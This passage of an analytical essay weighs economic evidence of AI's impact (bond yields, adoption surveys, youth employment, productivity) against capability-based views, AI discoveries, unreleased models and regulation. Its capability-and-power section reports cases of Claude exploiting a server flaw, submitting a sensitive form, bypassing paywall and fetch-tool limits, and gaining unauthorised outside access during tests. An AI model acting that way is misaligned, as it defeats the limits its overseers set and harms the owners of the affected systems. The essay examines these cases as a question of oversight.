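AI is only one possible reason for the increase. Rates in 2021 were exceptionally low because central banks were supporting economies through the pandemic, and they then raised rates sharply to fight inflation. Governments have also borrowed heavily. Any part of the increase that comes from AI needn't reflect a belief in AGI, because companies that borrow to build data centres push rates up now, whether or not the data centres become profitable.

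A modest rise could also hide a wide range of beliefs. The yield on a 30-year bond roughly reflects the average short-term rate that investors expect over its life. Suppose they see a 20% chance that AI will raise growth by 10 points for the last 20 of those 30 years, and otherwise expect no change. By Halperin's rule, the yield should rise by about

0.2 × 10 × 20/30 ≈ 1.3 points

Interest rates would rise by the same amount if investors were certain of 1.3 points of extra growth throughout. The test can therefore provide evidence against a confident forecast of explosive growth within a few years, but it can't do much to rule out a one-in-five chance of it.

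The one-for-one rule is uncertain. In the Anthropic model's substantial scenario, the economy grows at 4%, twice its normal rate, yet the return on capital in 2030 is only about half a percentage point higher than it would be without AI. Korinek and colleagues assume that a small rise in returns attracts a lot of extra capital, some of it from abroad. Their result shows that how much faster growth raises returns depends on how readily savers supply money, but it doesn't refute Halperin, because they don't model people's saving decisions directly.

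A later study, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, examined US bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell after a release and stayed lower for weeks. In the standard model, this means that investors expected less growth or thought extreme outcomes, whether disaster or vast abundance, were less likely. It would be odd for better AI to have this effect every time, but a release can disappoint investors who expected more. There were also few releases, so other news in the same weeks can distort the result.

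Unlike the catastrophe term, fear of job loss can lower interest rates, because workers who think AI may take their jobs in five years have good reason to save more now. Rates may also rise less than average growth would suggest if the gains from AI go mostly to a few very rich shareholders who save most of their income. Investors could therefore expect AI to transform the economy and still accept fairly low rates.

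Markets might also be wrong. An investor who is sure of explosive growth can short long-term bonds, and she would profit as soon as other investors agreed with her, even before AGI arrived. But she might lose money for years first, and most fund managers can't keep a losing position open that long. Bond prices in 2026 are probably better evidence of what large investors believe than of what AI will do. Those investors may also agree with Moll and Imas that AGI could arrive soon but raise growth to only 4% or 5%.

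## AI's observed effects on companies, jobs and society

Interest rates reflect what investors expect from AI. Surveys, payrolls and national accounts are better evidence of what it has done so far, and they now cover the four years since ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

### How many people and firms use AI

In surveys from 2026, the share of organisations using AI ranges from a sixth to nine-tenths. Most of the difference comes from who answers and what counts as use.

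The lowest figures come from a survey of US businesses that the Census Bureau runs every two weeks. U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts AI use at 17% to 20% of businesses for December 2025 to May 2026, and Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* reported a quarter in December 2026. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that the bureau changed its question in November 2025. It used to ask about AI in "producing goods or services" and now asks about "any of its business functions". A plumbing company that used a chatbot only for its accounts could truthfully have answered no in October and yes in December, so comparing figures from before and after the change without adjusting for it exaggerates growth.

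Most American businesses are small, and small businesses use AI less than large ones. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 18% of firms used AI around the turn of the year, but that those firms employed 32% of workers. By contrast, in McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisations regularly use AI somewhere. More than a third of the 1,719 respondents worked for organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion.

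Surveys of firms can miss employees who use AI on their own initiative. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of individuals used generative AI for work in November 2025, more than twice the share of firms.

The polling company Gallup asks more than 20,000 US employees at a time how often they use AI at work. The figures in the table come from *How Americans are using AI at work* (O'Brien and Sanders, 2026), *AI Use at Work Rises* (Kemp), *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (Kemp) and Gallup's summary for August 2026.

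| | A few times a year or more | A few times a week or more | Daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 21% | – | – |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 45% | 23% | 10% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 46% | about 25% | 12% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 50% | 28% | 13% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 53% | 32% | 16% |

In the year to August 2026, the share of employees who use AI at all grew by less than a fifth, while the share who use it daily grew by 60%. Much of the growth therefore probably comes from existing users using AI more often. Still, five in six employees don't use it on a typical day.

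Usage logs record what people ask AI to do, so they don't depend on anyone's memory. The Anthropic Economic Index sorts conversations with Claude by the kind of job they relate to and by whether the user hands over the task or works through it with the model. These logs cover only one company's customers, and they don't measure whether using Claude saved time.

### Why individual gains don't reach profits

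In McKinsey's survey, 80% of respondents say AI has improved their own productivity, but only 37% say it has contributed anything to their organisation's operating profit. The profit figure is about the same as in 2025, even though the share of organisations using AI on a large scale rose from 38% to 44%.

Saving time doesn't always increase profit. If AI saves the plumbing company's bookkeeper five hours a week, she may use them to check the ledger twice or go home on time. The AI also costs money, and a fifth of McKinsey's respondents say running costs have limited their organisation's use of it. Competition may also force the company to pass the savings on to customers.

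The share of respondents reporting any effect from AI stayed at 37%, but this is fairly weak evidence that AI's benefits have stalled. The figure is based on managers' opinions, and few managers can isolate AI's contribution to profit. The share could also stay the same even if the effects grew. But larger effects don't seem to have become more common either. Only 6% of respondents attribute at least 5% of operating profit to AI and call its value significant, the same share as a year earlier.

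Nearly three-quarters of this successful 6% have fundamentally redesigned how they work, compared with a quarter of the others. Tinkoff and colleagues infer that redesign led to the success, which fits the trial in which start-ups earned more after learning how other firms had reorganised around AI. But McKinsey, which sells advice on redesign, picked out the successful firms afterwards, so they may have redesigned partly because they could afford to.

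### Missing office jobs and young workers

The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would if employment had stayed on its path from 2005 to 2019, according to *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report from the Burning Glass Institute and the group RAISE US. There are about 31.9 million such jobs, compared with the 33.4 million that path predicts (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). The researchers attribute the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

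An estimate like this depends heavily on the assumed trend. The shortfall is 4.5% after about seven years, so it disappears if job growth would have been two-thirds of a percentage point a year below that trend anyway. The report's other main finding, which doesn't depend on a trend, is that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

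That fall began in April 2023, which is too early for AI to have started it. ChatGPT was five months old, and even in mid-2025 only about 9% of firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI, in response to its older, narrower survey question. The researchers accept that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, look at who is missing. They use monthly records for 3.5 to 5 million employees from the payroll company ADP, and sort occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could help with. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by 10% in the other three. Compared with keeping pace, the shortfall is

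1 − 0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 19%

The gap for young workers was 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Firms are hiring fewer young people into jobs exposed to AI rather than pushing more of them out. Base pay has hardly changed.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no sign of economy-wide job losses, which is consistent with a 19% employment shortfall among young workers in the exposed groups. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the workers in the data, and about 57% of them were in those groups, so the shortfall comes to about 1% of all jobs. Even if AI caused the whole shortfall, it would be hard to see in total employment.

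Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard have the best data on who uses AI. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), they surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, such as accounting and software development, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared chatbot users with non-users in the same occupation, before and after ChatGPT's release.

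Users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9% more than non-users, but they had already earned more before chatbots existed. After accounting for this, Humlum and Vestergaard find no effect on pay or hours and rule out average effects above 2% up to December 2024. This holds even for people who use chatbots every day or think they save over an hour a day.

But chatbot users were more likely to have moved into a new occupation. The earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than other employed people's, but they are too few to change the average. Humlum and Vestergaard think chatbots may help people do work they lack the expertise for. Another possible explanation is that people who have just changed jobs find chatbots especially useful.

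### Why the job studies seem to disagree

| Study | Comparison | Latest data | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burning Glass Institute | White-collar employment with its trend before the pandemic | 2026 | 1.5 million fewer jobs |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Young people in exposed occupations with young people in other occupations | June 2026 | 19% shortfall |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Chatbot users, and firms that encourage chatbots, with others in the same occupation | December 2024 | No effect on pay or hours above 2% |

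The Danish and American studies both find little change in pay, and neither finds a general loss of jobs. Humlum and Vestergaard also find that early-career employment has declined in several occupations exposed to AI in Denmark.

But the share of young workers changed in much the same way at firms that encourage chatbots as at other firms. Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that firms' adoption of AI could account for at most 0.14 points of the roughly 0.6-percentage-point fall in young workers' share of Danish employment, or less than a quarter.

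This doesn't fully rule out AI as a cause of the rest. A Danish accounting firm that uses chatbots and one that doesn't might both stop hiring juniors because they expect AI to do junior work soon. The Danish method would find no difference between them and miss the effect. A comparison between occupations would detect the change, but it would also pick up anything else that hurt accounting more than, say, nursing. The Danish data also end before agents became useful, and the American gap has widened since then.

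Rising interest rates are the best-known rival explanation for the fall in entry-level hiring. Rates began rising in March 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, and expensive borrowing discourages hiring. Iscenko and Millet (2026) call the AI explanation flawed and don't think the payroll data are an early sign of AI displacing workers. In their February reply, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues grant that interest rates affect overall employment but deny that rates explain why entry-level hiring fell so unevenly.

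The August revision of the payroll study tests several rival causes. Before adjustments, young people's employment grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. The gap is still 18 points after adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, and it kept widening after rates peaked and began to fall. However, the sensitivity measure is based on rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may understate how much the 2022 rate increases hurt office work.

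Allowing for the share of graduates in each occupation matters more, and halves the gap to 9 points. Also allowing for interest rates and remote work leaves a gap of 8 points that could be due to chance. Graduates may have had a bad few years for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic. But language models are particularly good at what degrees teach, so adjusting for the share of graduates may remove part of AI's real effect.

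Exposed occupations had also boomed in the pandemic. By mid-2020 they had gained 13 points relative to the least exposed occupations, and they have since lost 30. The reversal of that boom accounts for about 13 of the 30 points, so the other 17 need another explanation.

Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13 points among ADP's clients but only 2 points in the Census Bureau's large household survey. The two sources match closely for professional, information and financial services. They differ mainly for education, health and public administration, where exposed young workers did well in the national survey. So the decline in office industries is probably real, but the 19% figure shouldn't be applied to the whole country.

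The best evidence that AI contributed to the fall in young people's employment comes from combining the payroll data with the Anthropic Economic Index. The fall was largest in occupations where users hand whole tasks to Claude, and there was no similar fall where they mostly work alongside it. Interest rates wouldn't explain that pattern. AI has probably reduced entry-level hiring in some office jobs, but the size of the effect is unknown.

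Employers' own reports suggest a smaller effect. Kentucky Chamber's *New Report Examines How AI Is Reshaping Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) describes a survey of nearly 1,500 executives by the Strada Institute. Among employers that had at least explored AI, 46% said they increased entry-level hiring in 2025 and 13% said they reduced it. These figures count employers rather than jobs, and cover all entry-level roles, including those AI can't do. A company that uses AI may, for example, hire more warehouse staff because it is growing.

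Companies have also predicted AI job cuts more often than they have made them. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year. In 2026, only 14% reported that it had, but 39% now expect cuts. Researchers could learn more by linking firms' AI use to their 2026 payrolls, as the Danish study did for earlier years. They can't do this with ADP's records because the firms in them are anonymous.

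### Growth from building AI and growth from using it

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, Axios reported in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*. The government had revised the figure upwards, partly because of AI-related business investment.

Building data centres raises GDP immediately, even if nobody ever uses them. The Next Web's *McKinsey’s new AI report argues the productivity payoff is real but conditional* (2026) reports that the five largest cloud companies are on track to invest over $650 billion in 2026. Only the *increase* in such spending adds to growth, and imported equipment doesn't count towards US output. If spending rises by $200 billion in a $30 trillion economy, and half of the increase pays for imported chips, it directly adds about 0.3 percentage points to growth that year. If spending then stays at its new level,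 it adds nothing to growth the next year.

If firms benefit widely from *using* AI, output per hour of work should rise. In the third quarter it was 2.1% higher than a year before, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That growth rate is at the low end of its range over the past two years, so there is no sign of an AI surge. But the data could easily hide a small benefit. Korinek and colleagues' rough mid-2026 inputs imply that AI had raised total factor productivity by only 0.3% in about two years, far less than productivity normally varies.

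A jump in output per hour wouldn't prove that firms were using AI well, because a data centre produces a lot with very few staff. Total factor productivity is a better measure because it subtracts the contribution of the extra buildings and chips, but economists estimate it with a delay and often revise it.

Employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of national income in the third quarter, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy*. If the year ends as it has gone so far, 2026 will be the first year below half since records began in 1929. (The 60% in the Anthropic model is a broader measure of labour's share, so the two numbers aren't comparable.)

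Economists would expect labour's share of income to fall if AI replaced workers, but that share had been declining for decades before ChatGPT. The AI boom can also lower it without replacing anyone, because Nvidia and other suppliers earn huge profits with relatively few employees. To tell these causes apart, an economist could check whether labour's share is falling in the industries that use AI most, or mainly in those that sell it.

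### Students, scientists and effects nobody measures well

A Stanford review in November 2026 found 1,686 papers on AI in schools, but only 52 could show cause and effect. Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* reports that students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently. The programmers who scored worse on a quiz after learning with an AI assistant fit this pattern.

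These studies can help a teacher choose how to use AI, but they don't show what it has done to a generation of students. National test scores won't easily show that either, because today's students also missed school in the pandemic, and nearly all of them can use a chatbot at home, which leaves no good comparison group.

In *AI in Science*, Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. The scientists said AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average, and almost half used it every day. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25% said it had shrunk.

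The growing backlog looks like a weak link. If AI helps a biologist generate ten hypotheses a week instead of two, but her laboratory can still test only one, the backlog grows by nine a week instead of one, and she saves time without making discoveries faster. The scientists also estimated the seven hours themselves, and METR's first trial showed how wrong such estimates can be. Counting completed experiments would be a useful check.

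Many other social effects have no good measure. GDP leaves out nearly all the value of the free tutoring, medical information and company people get from chatbots, as well as any harm to friendships or mental health. Nobody tracks over many years whether people who rely on AI lose skills or become worse at telling true information from false. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up with jobs* finds that labor statistics are poor at capturing jobs that new technologies create, so a count of lost jobs may be more complete than a count of new ones.

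Averages can also hide differences between the executives who usually decide how fast to introduce AI and the people who work under them. In McKinsey's survey, 47% of middle managers and ordinary staff reported at least one bad effect, such as more stress or pressure to take on more work, compared with 31% of executives and senior managers.

### Is AI spreading faster than electricity and computers did?

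Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will diffuse slowly, meaning that people will be slow to start using it and organisations will be slow to change to make good use of it. So far these two changes have happened at very different speeds.

Electricity is the classic case of slow change. Thomas Edison opened his power station in New York in 1882, but in 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share reached half around 1920. The economic historian Paul David explained the delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Factory owners had built tall, cramped buildings around a steam engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts, and at first many replaced the engine with one big motor. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work, which often required a new building.

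Computers spread faster than this, and AI has spread faster still. The economist Alan Krueger found that the share of US workers using a computer at work rose from about 25% in 1984 to 37% in 1989. Gallup's figure for AI rose from 21% to 53% in three years. This comparison overstates AI's lead, since Gallup counts people who use it a few times a year, while many office workers in 1984 used their computers all day. Still, Humlum and Vestergaard cite research finding that workers have adopted chatbots faster than any other new technology. This is probably because a chatbot runs on a phone or computer that people already own, while electricity needed new wiring and early computers cost thousands of dollars.

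Organisations have changed much more slowly. Three-quarters of McKinsey's less successful respondents haven't fundamentally redesigned their work, much like the factory owners who replaced only the engine. The flat profit figure, the Danish results and ordinary productivity growth all fit Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis. Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* also finds that AI's benefits seem concentrated in individual tasks rather than in wider workplace systems.

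The payroll study fits less well. If AI caused even half of the shortfall in young people's employment, it changed hiring within four years, at a time when most firms said they didn't use it. Companies have also invested quickly, but that reflects what they expect from AI more than what its users have gained.

Economists call this combination of heavy investment and unimpressive productivity a *productivity J-curve*. Firms first spend time and money on training and reorganisation, which national accounts mostly treat as a cost rather than an investment, so measured productivity falls before it rises. There is some evidence of such spending in Denmark, where about 17% of chatbot users at workplaces that promote the tools have taken on new tasks, such as checking AI output. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics",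 but American productivity growth sped up in the mid-1990s.

The J-curve can also be used to excuse a technology that will never raise productivity much, because in its early years such a technology looks the same as one that eventually will. A better test is whether the firms that were first to redesign their work, by 2026, pull ahead of similar firms within a few years. If they don't, slow diffusion is no longer a good explanation for the missing gains.

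## Events that economic statistics miss

Following firms for a few more years would improve the evidence on AI and productivity, but it would still miss much of what AI did in 2026, including some striking results that had no customers and some worrying ones that caused no losses. These cases are a hard test for the view that we should judge AI by its measured effects and stop asking about AGI.

### Discoveries with almost no effect on output

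The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and engineers use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether the speed of a smooth three-dimensional flow could grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can. In the proof, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth outside force sets it moving.

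On 1 September 2026, OpenAI set agents to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems and some easier problems. About 100 agents settled a related question about fluids without viscosity in roughly 50 hours. OpenAI's researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and passed useful ideas between groups. About 10,000 agents working together found the solution to Navier–Stokes 88 hours after the first agents started, and Astra took another 17 hours to write it in a form that a computer could check.

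OpenAI's executives put the project's cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The agents wrote about 300 billion tokens across all the problems, which Willison calculates would cost $15 million at Astra's public prices. The US economy produces that much in about 16 seconds. National accounts also value a company's own research at its cost, so the project would have added about as much to GDP even if the agents had found nothing.

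Anthropic settled another old question in December. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every transformation of a certain kind on an infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller part of the space into itself, as rotating a ball leaves its axis in place. In 2013 Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a proof that the answer was yes, but a gap came to light within days and they withdrew it. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) tells this history and describes the five-page paper in which Claude proved that the answer is no, by constructing a transformation with no such part. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) rebuilt the computer-checked version, which passed three separate proof checkers.

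Claude's proof built on an October result from OpenAI about a less ambitious version of the problem. On 5 November, Claude read a construction based on that result, and by 14 November it had its own proof. New ideas can evidently spread very fast among AI systems that do mathematics.

GDP can leave out both discoveries and still be a good measure of impact. Aircraft designers will keep using the same equations, because no real fluid reaches infinite speed, and the proof about infinite-dimensional spaces has no obvious commercial use. If the ideas turn out to be useful in 20 years, output can rise then. But an economist who used GDP to judge how capable AI had become would have missed one of the largest advances of the year.

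A single success is also weak evidence about ordinary performance. OpenAI tried every open Millennium problem, with researchers choosing where to concentrate its AI agents, and announced a solution to one. Discoveries like this are evidence of what AI can do at its best, when it has a lot of computing power and a problem whose solution a computer can check.

### Attacks that never happened

A digital signature lets your browser confirm that it is connected to your bank and not to an impostor. HAWK, a signature scheme designed to remain secure against quantum computers, was a candidate for a US government standard, and experts had reviewed it for two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found a much better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The one researcher who guided the model wasn't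 an expert in this branch of cryptography and mostly gave advice on managing the project.

For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions were still impractical to break, but HAWK would have needed keys twice as long to provide the intended security, which removed much of its appeal. Its designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic published the attack, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

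Nobody had deployed HAWK, so nobody lost any money. If banks had adopted it and attackers had found the flaw first, the damage might have been enormous, but GDP doesn't count avoided damage. Damage can even raise GDP, since the banks' spending on a replacement would have counted as output.

It is hard to say how much harm the discovery prevented, because human cryptographers might have found the flaw before anyone used HAWK. In an earlier contest of this kind, they showed that several proposals were insecure and broke one in an hour on a laptop.

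Software flaws show up more clearly in statistics. By mid-November 2026, more than 100,000 had entered the public record that year, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, so the number of exploited flaws has roughly doubled, from less than 700 in 2025 to about 1,400 in 2026.

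More recorded flaws can also be good news, because a company can fix a flaw only after someone finds it. Whether the increase makes software safer depends on how fast people can check and repair the flaws AI finds, and Anthropic reports that they are struggling to keep up. In a related project, Claude took a week to improve an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used method of encrypting data. Two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that the attack was correct.

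Changes in the risk of rare disasters are also hard to detect in observed data. Suppose AI raises the annual chance of a $1 trillion cyberattack from 1% to 2%. The expected cost rises by $10 billion a year, but the chance of getting through ten years without such an attack falls only from 90% to 82%. A decade of data would probably look the same whether or not AI had doubled the risk.

The obvious remedy is to measure more than GDP. Aviation regulators learn a lot from reports of planes that nearly collided, and governments could collect similar reports of near misses involving AI. This would make impact measures much more useful for safety, although a system can have a near miss only after someone has started using it.

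### Models the public can't use

On 28 August, six days before it released Astra, OpenAI began training the stronger model that solved Navier–Stokes. So OpenAI already had a better model while people argued about whether Astra was AGI.

This seems to be common. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said that both companies have unreleased models that are far more powerful than their public ones and difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe the companies can release these models safely. Some think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

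The sources are anonymous, so outsiders can't check their claims about control. There is better evidence that the unreleased models are very capable. Besides the solution to Navier–Stokes, Mills mentions the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open for more than 150 years. An Anthropic mathematician produced the proof with an unreleased version of Claude.

Slow adoption and the time it takes to publish statistics add to the delay. If employment figures lag a year behind the best models, and time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the newest figures reflect models with about a tenth of the best models' time horizon. If a developer never releases a model, the figures never reflect it.

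Impact data can't guide the decision whether to release a model, because a model that nobody outside the company has used hasn't affected the public. Whoever makes this decision has to rely on tests of what the model can do. After release, a developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but someone may already have used it in an attack. If people have downloaded the weights, the developer can't take them back.

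Keeping a model inside the company doesn't remove the need for this decision either. In April 2026, Anthropic was already using Mythos Preview heavily for coding and generating data, though only some customers had access. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The most important effect of such a model may be on the next model, and no national survey measures that effect.

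### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor reply to much of this by distinguishing a system's capability, which is a property of the system itself, from its *power*, its ability to change the world around it. Power depends on what people allow the system to do.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that discussions of AI risk often confuse an AI's capabilities with the power people give it. Their example is the definition of "powerful AI" by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei's "powerful AI" can prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels, which are capabilities. It can also take actions on the internet, order materials and direct experiments, but only if someone gives it a connection, a budget and a laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that however capable AI becomes, people can still choose to keep it as a tool under human oversight.

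They expect businesses to make this choice most of the time, because deploying AI without adequate oversight risks expensive failures. They cite self-driving cars and AI assistants as areas where such incentives have worked, and they want regulation to strengthen those incentives where necessary. They see no reason for the incentives to disappear once AI passes whatever level we call AGI.

Companies and governments will sometimes get this wrong, so Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend resilience, which means preparing society to withstand failures and attacks that nobody predicted in detail. A hospital with offline backups can recover from ransomware whether a person or an AI wrote it. Neither resilience nor the early-warning systems they want for self-improving AI requires knowing when AGI has arrived.

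Narayanan and Kapoor don't recommend waiting for economic data before doing anything, so the lateness objection doesn't work against them. In their view, HAWK is an encouraging case. A capable model found a weakness, the company that ran it warned the designers in June, and nobody got hurt. The agents that solved Navier–Stokes had very little power because they worked in isolation, with a stored copy of the internet instead of the live one. The unreleased models also partly support the argument, since both companies have so far held back systems they could presumably sell for a lot of money. However, some employees told Mills they fear that executives will eventually choose profits over safety.

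A harder case for their reply is Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes four kinds of behaviour on real websites:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form when it should not have
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to evade limits on the tool it used to fetch web pages.

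Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic found that the cases had minimal real-world impact, and it suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

The suspension fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because Claude could act on these websites only through a connection that Anthropic was able to take away. The last two kinds of behaviour don't fit so well, because someone had decided what Claude could reach and Claude found a way to reach more. Restrictions limit a system only if it can't get around them, so the power that people give to a system depends partly on how capable it is.

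People can also give AI systems power by accident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests, after a configuration mistake had connected a supposed simulation to the internet. One happened in January, but Anthropic didn't discover it until August.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blames the incidents of that summer partly on poor operational security, which is a failure to control the model's power, and partly on the model's motivated reasoning and its willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Better security would have prevented the incidents without changing either tendency, and a more capable model with the same tendencies would need stronger barriers.

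Narayanan and Kapoor are right that limiting a system's power is one of the best ways to make it safer, and that doing so doesn't require a definition of AGI. But whoever sets the limits has to know whether the system can get around them, which requires testing its capabilities before giving it a connection. An early-warning system for self-improvement would also have to measure capability, because economic effects would appear too late to provide early warning.

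### Rules that don't depend on AGI

Lawmakers and companies have begun to write rules of this kind. The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024, and California's governor signed SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, in September 2025. OpenAI has its own safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in the US Congress, none of which had become law by early December 2026.

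| Rule | What it depends on | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 calculations in training, or a decision by the European Commission | The developer must test the model, reduce serious risks and report incidents |
| SB 53, as signed | More than 10^26 calculations in training, with extra duties for companies with revenue above $500 million | The developer must publish safety information and report serious incidents |
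| OpenAI's framework, 2025 version | Dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cyberattacks or AI self-improvement | OpenAI must add safeguards before release, and during development at the highest level |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government tests before a company uses or releases a model | The government can block a release |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | The planned release of an advanced model | The developer needs approval first |
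| FRONTIER Act (revised bill) | Checks by independent organisations | The government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards |

Training compute is easy to base a rule on because the developer can estimate it before training starts, and two people who count the calculations will get roughly the same answer. But it is a poor guide to danger, because algorithms keep improving. If they become three times as efficient each year, matching a model that took 10^26 calculations in September 2025 will take only about 1.1 × 10^25 two years later. Increasingly capable models will therefore fall below a fixed threshold.

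Most of the Claude models released in 2026 probably fall below the threshold in California's SB 53, since Kaplan disclosed that they took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train. The law may still apply to Anthropic because of its largest models. SB 53 also requires a state agency to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027, and the European Commission can add a model that falls below the EU's threshold. Both provisions imply that compute is a temporary stand-in for capability.

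A law can also specify the harm it is meant to prevent. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute in certain ways, such as by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Large developers must also send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally, so the law covers some activity the public can't see.

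Named dangers are closer to what people are worried about than a count of calculations, but someone has to judge whether a model poses them. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim. As in the dispute over whether Astra is AGI, a company and its critics drew different conclusions about a model, but this dispute was at least about a particular danger, and METR had access to unpublished evidence.

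The SAFE AI Act would address several weaknesses of impact data. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally, which would bring outside scrutiny to unreleased models. The regulator could also limit how fast capabilities grow and require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. They mainly object that most measures would take 18 months to start. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would be about 30 times as long by then.

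These rules don't require regulators to define AGI or wait for its effects. They measure capability, as a cognitive definition does, but people choose which capabilities to measure based on the harm each could do. A regulator can apply the rules before a system is released, and no company has to declare that it has built AGI.

Generality still matters to regulators. The EU's rules for general-purpose models apply only to models with "significant generality", a much lower standard than AGI. A list of named dangers also includes only those that someone thought of, and a more general system is more likely to have a dangerous ability that isn't on the list. A regulator therefore has a reason to measure breadth even if it never uses the word AGI.

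The existing rules also do little to help governments prepare for AI's effects on work. Bookkeeping isn't a dangerous capability, but a government planning to retrain office workers needs to know when AI can do it. The government could use the same method. For example, it could choose twenty common occupations, test the best models each year on a month of real work in each, and promise to expand retraining once AI can do five of them acceptably. To get an early warning, it would have to persuade or require companies to let it test unreleased models.
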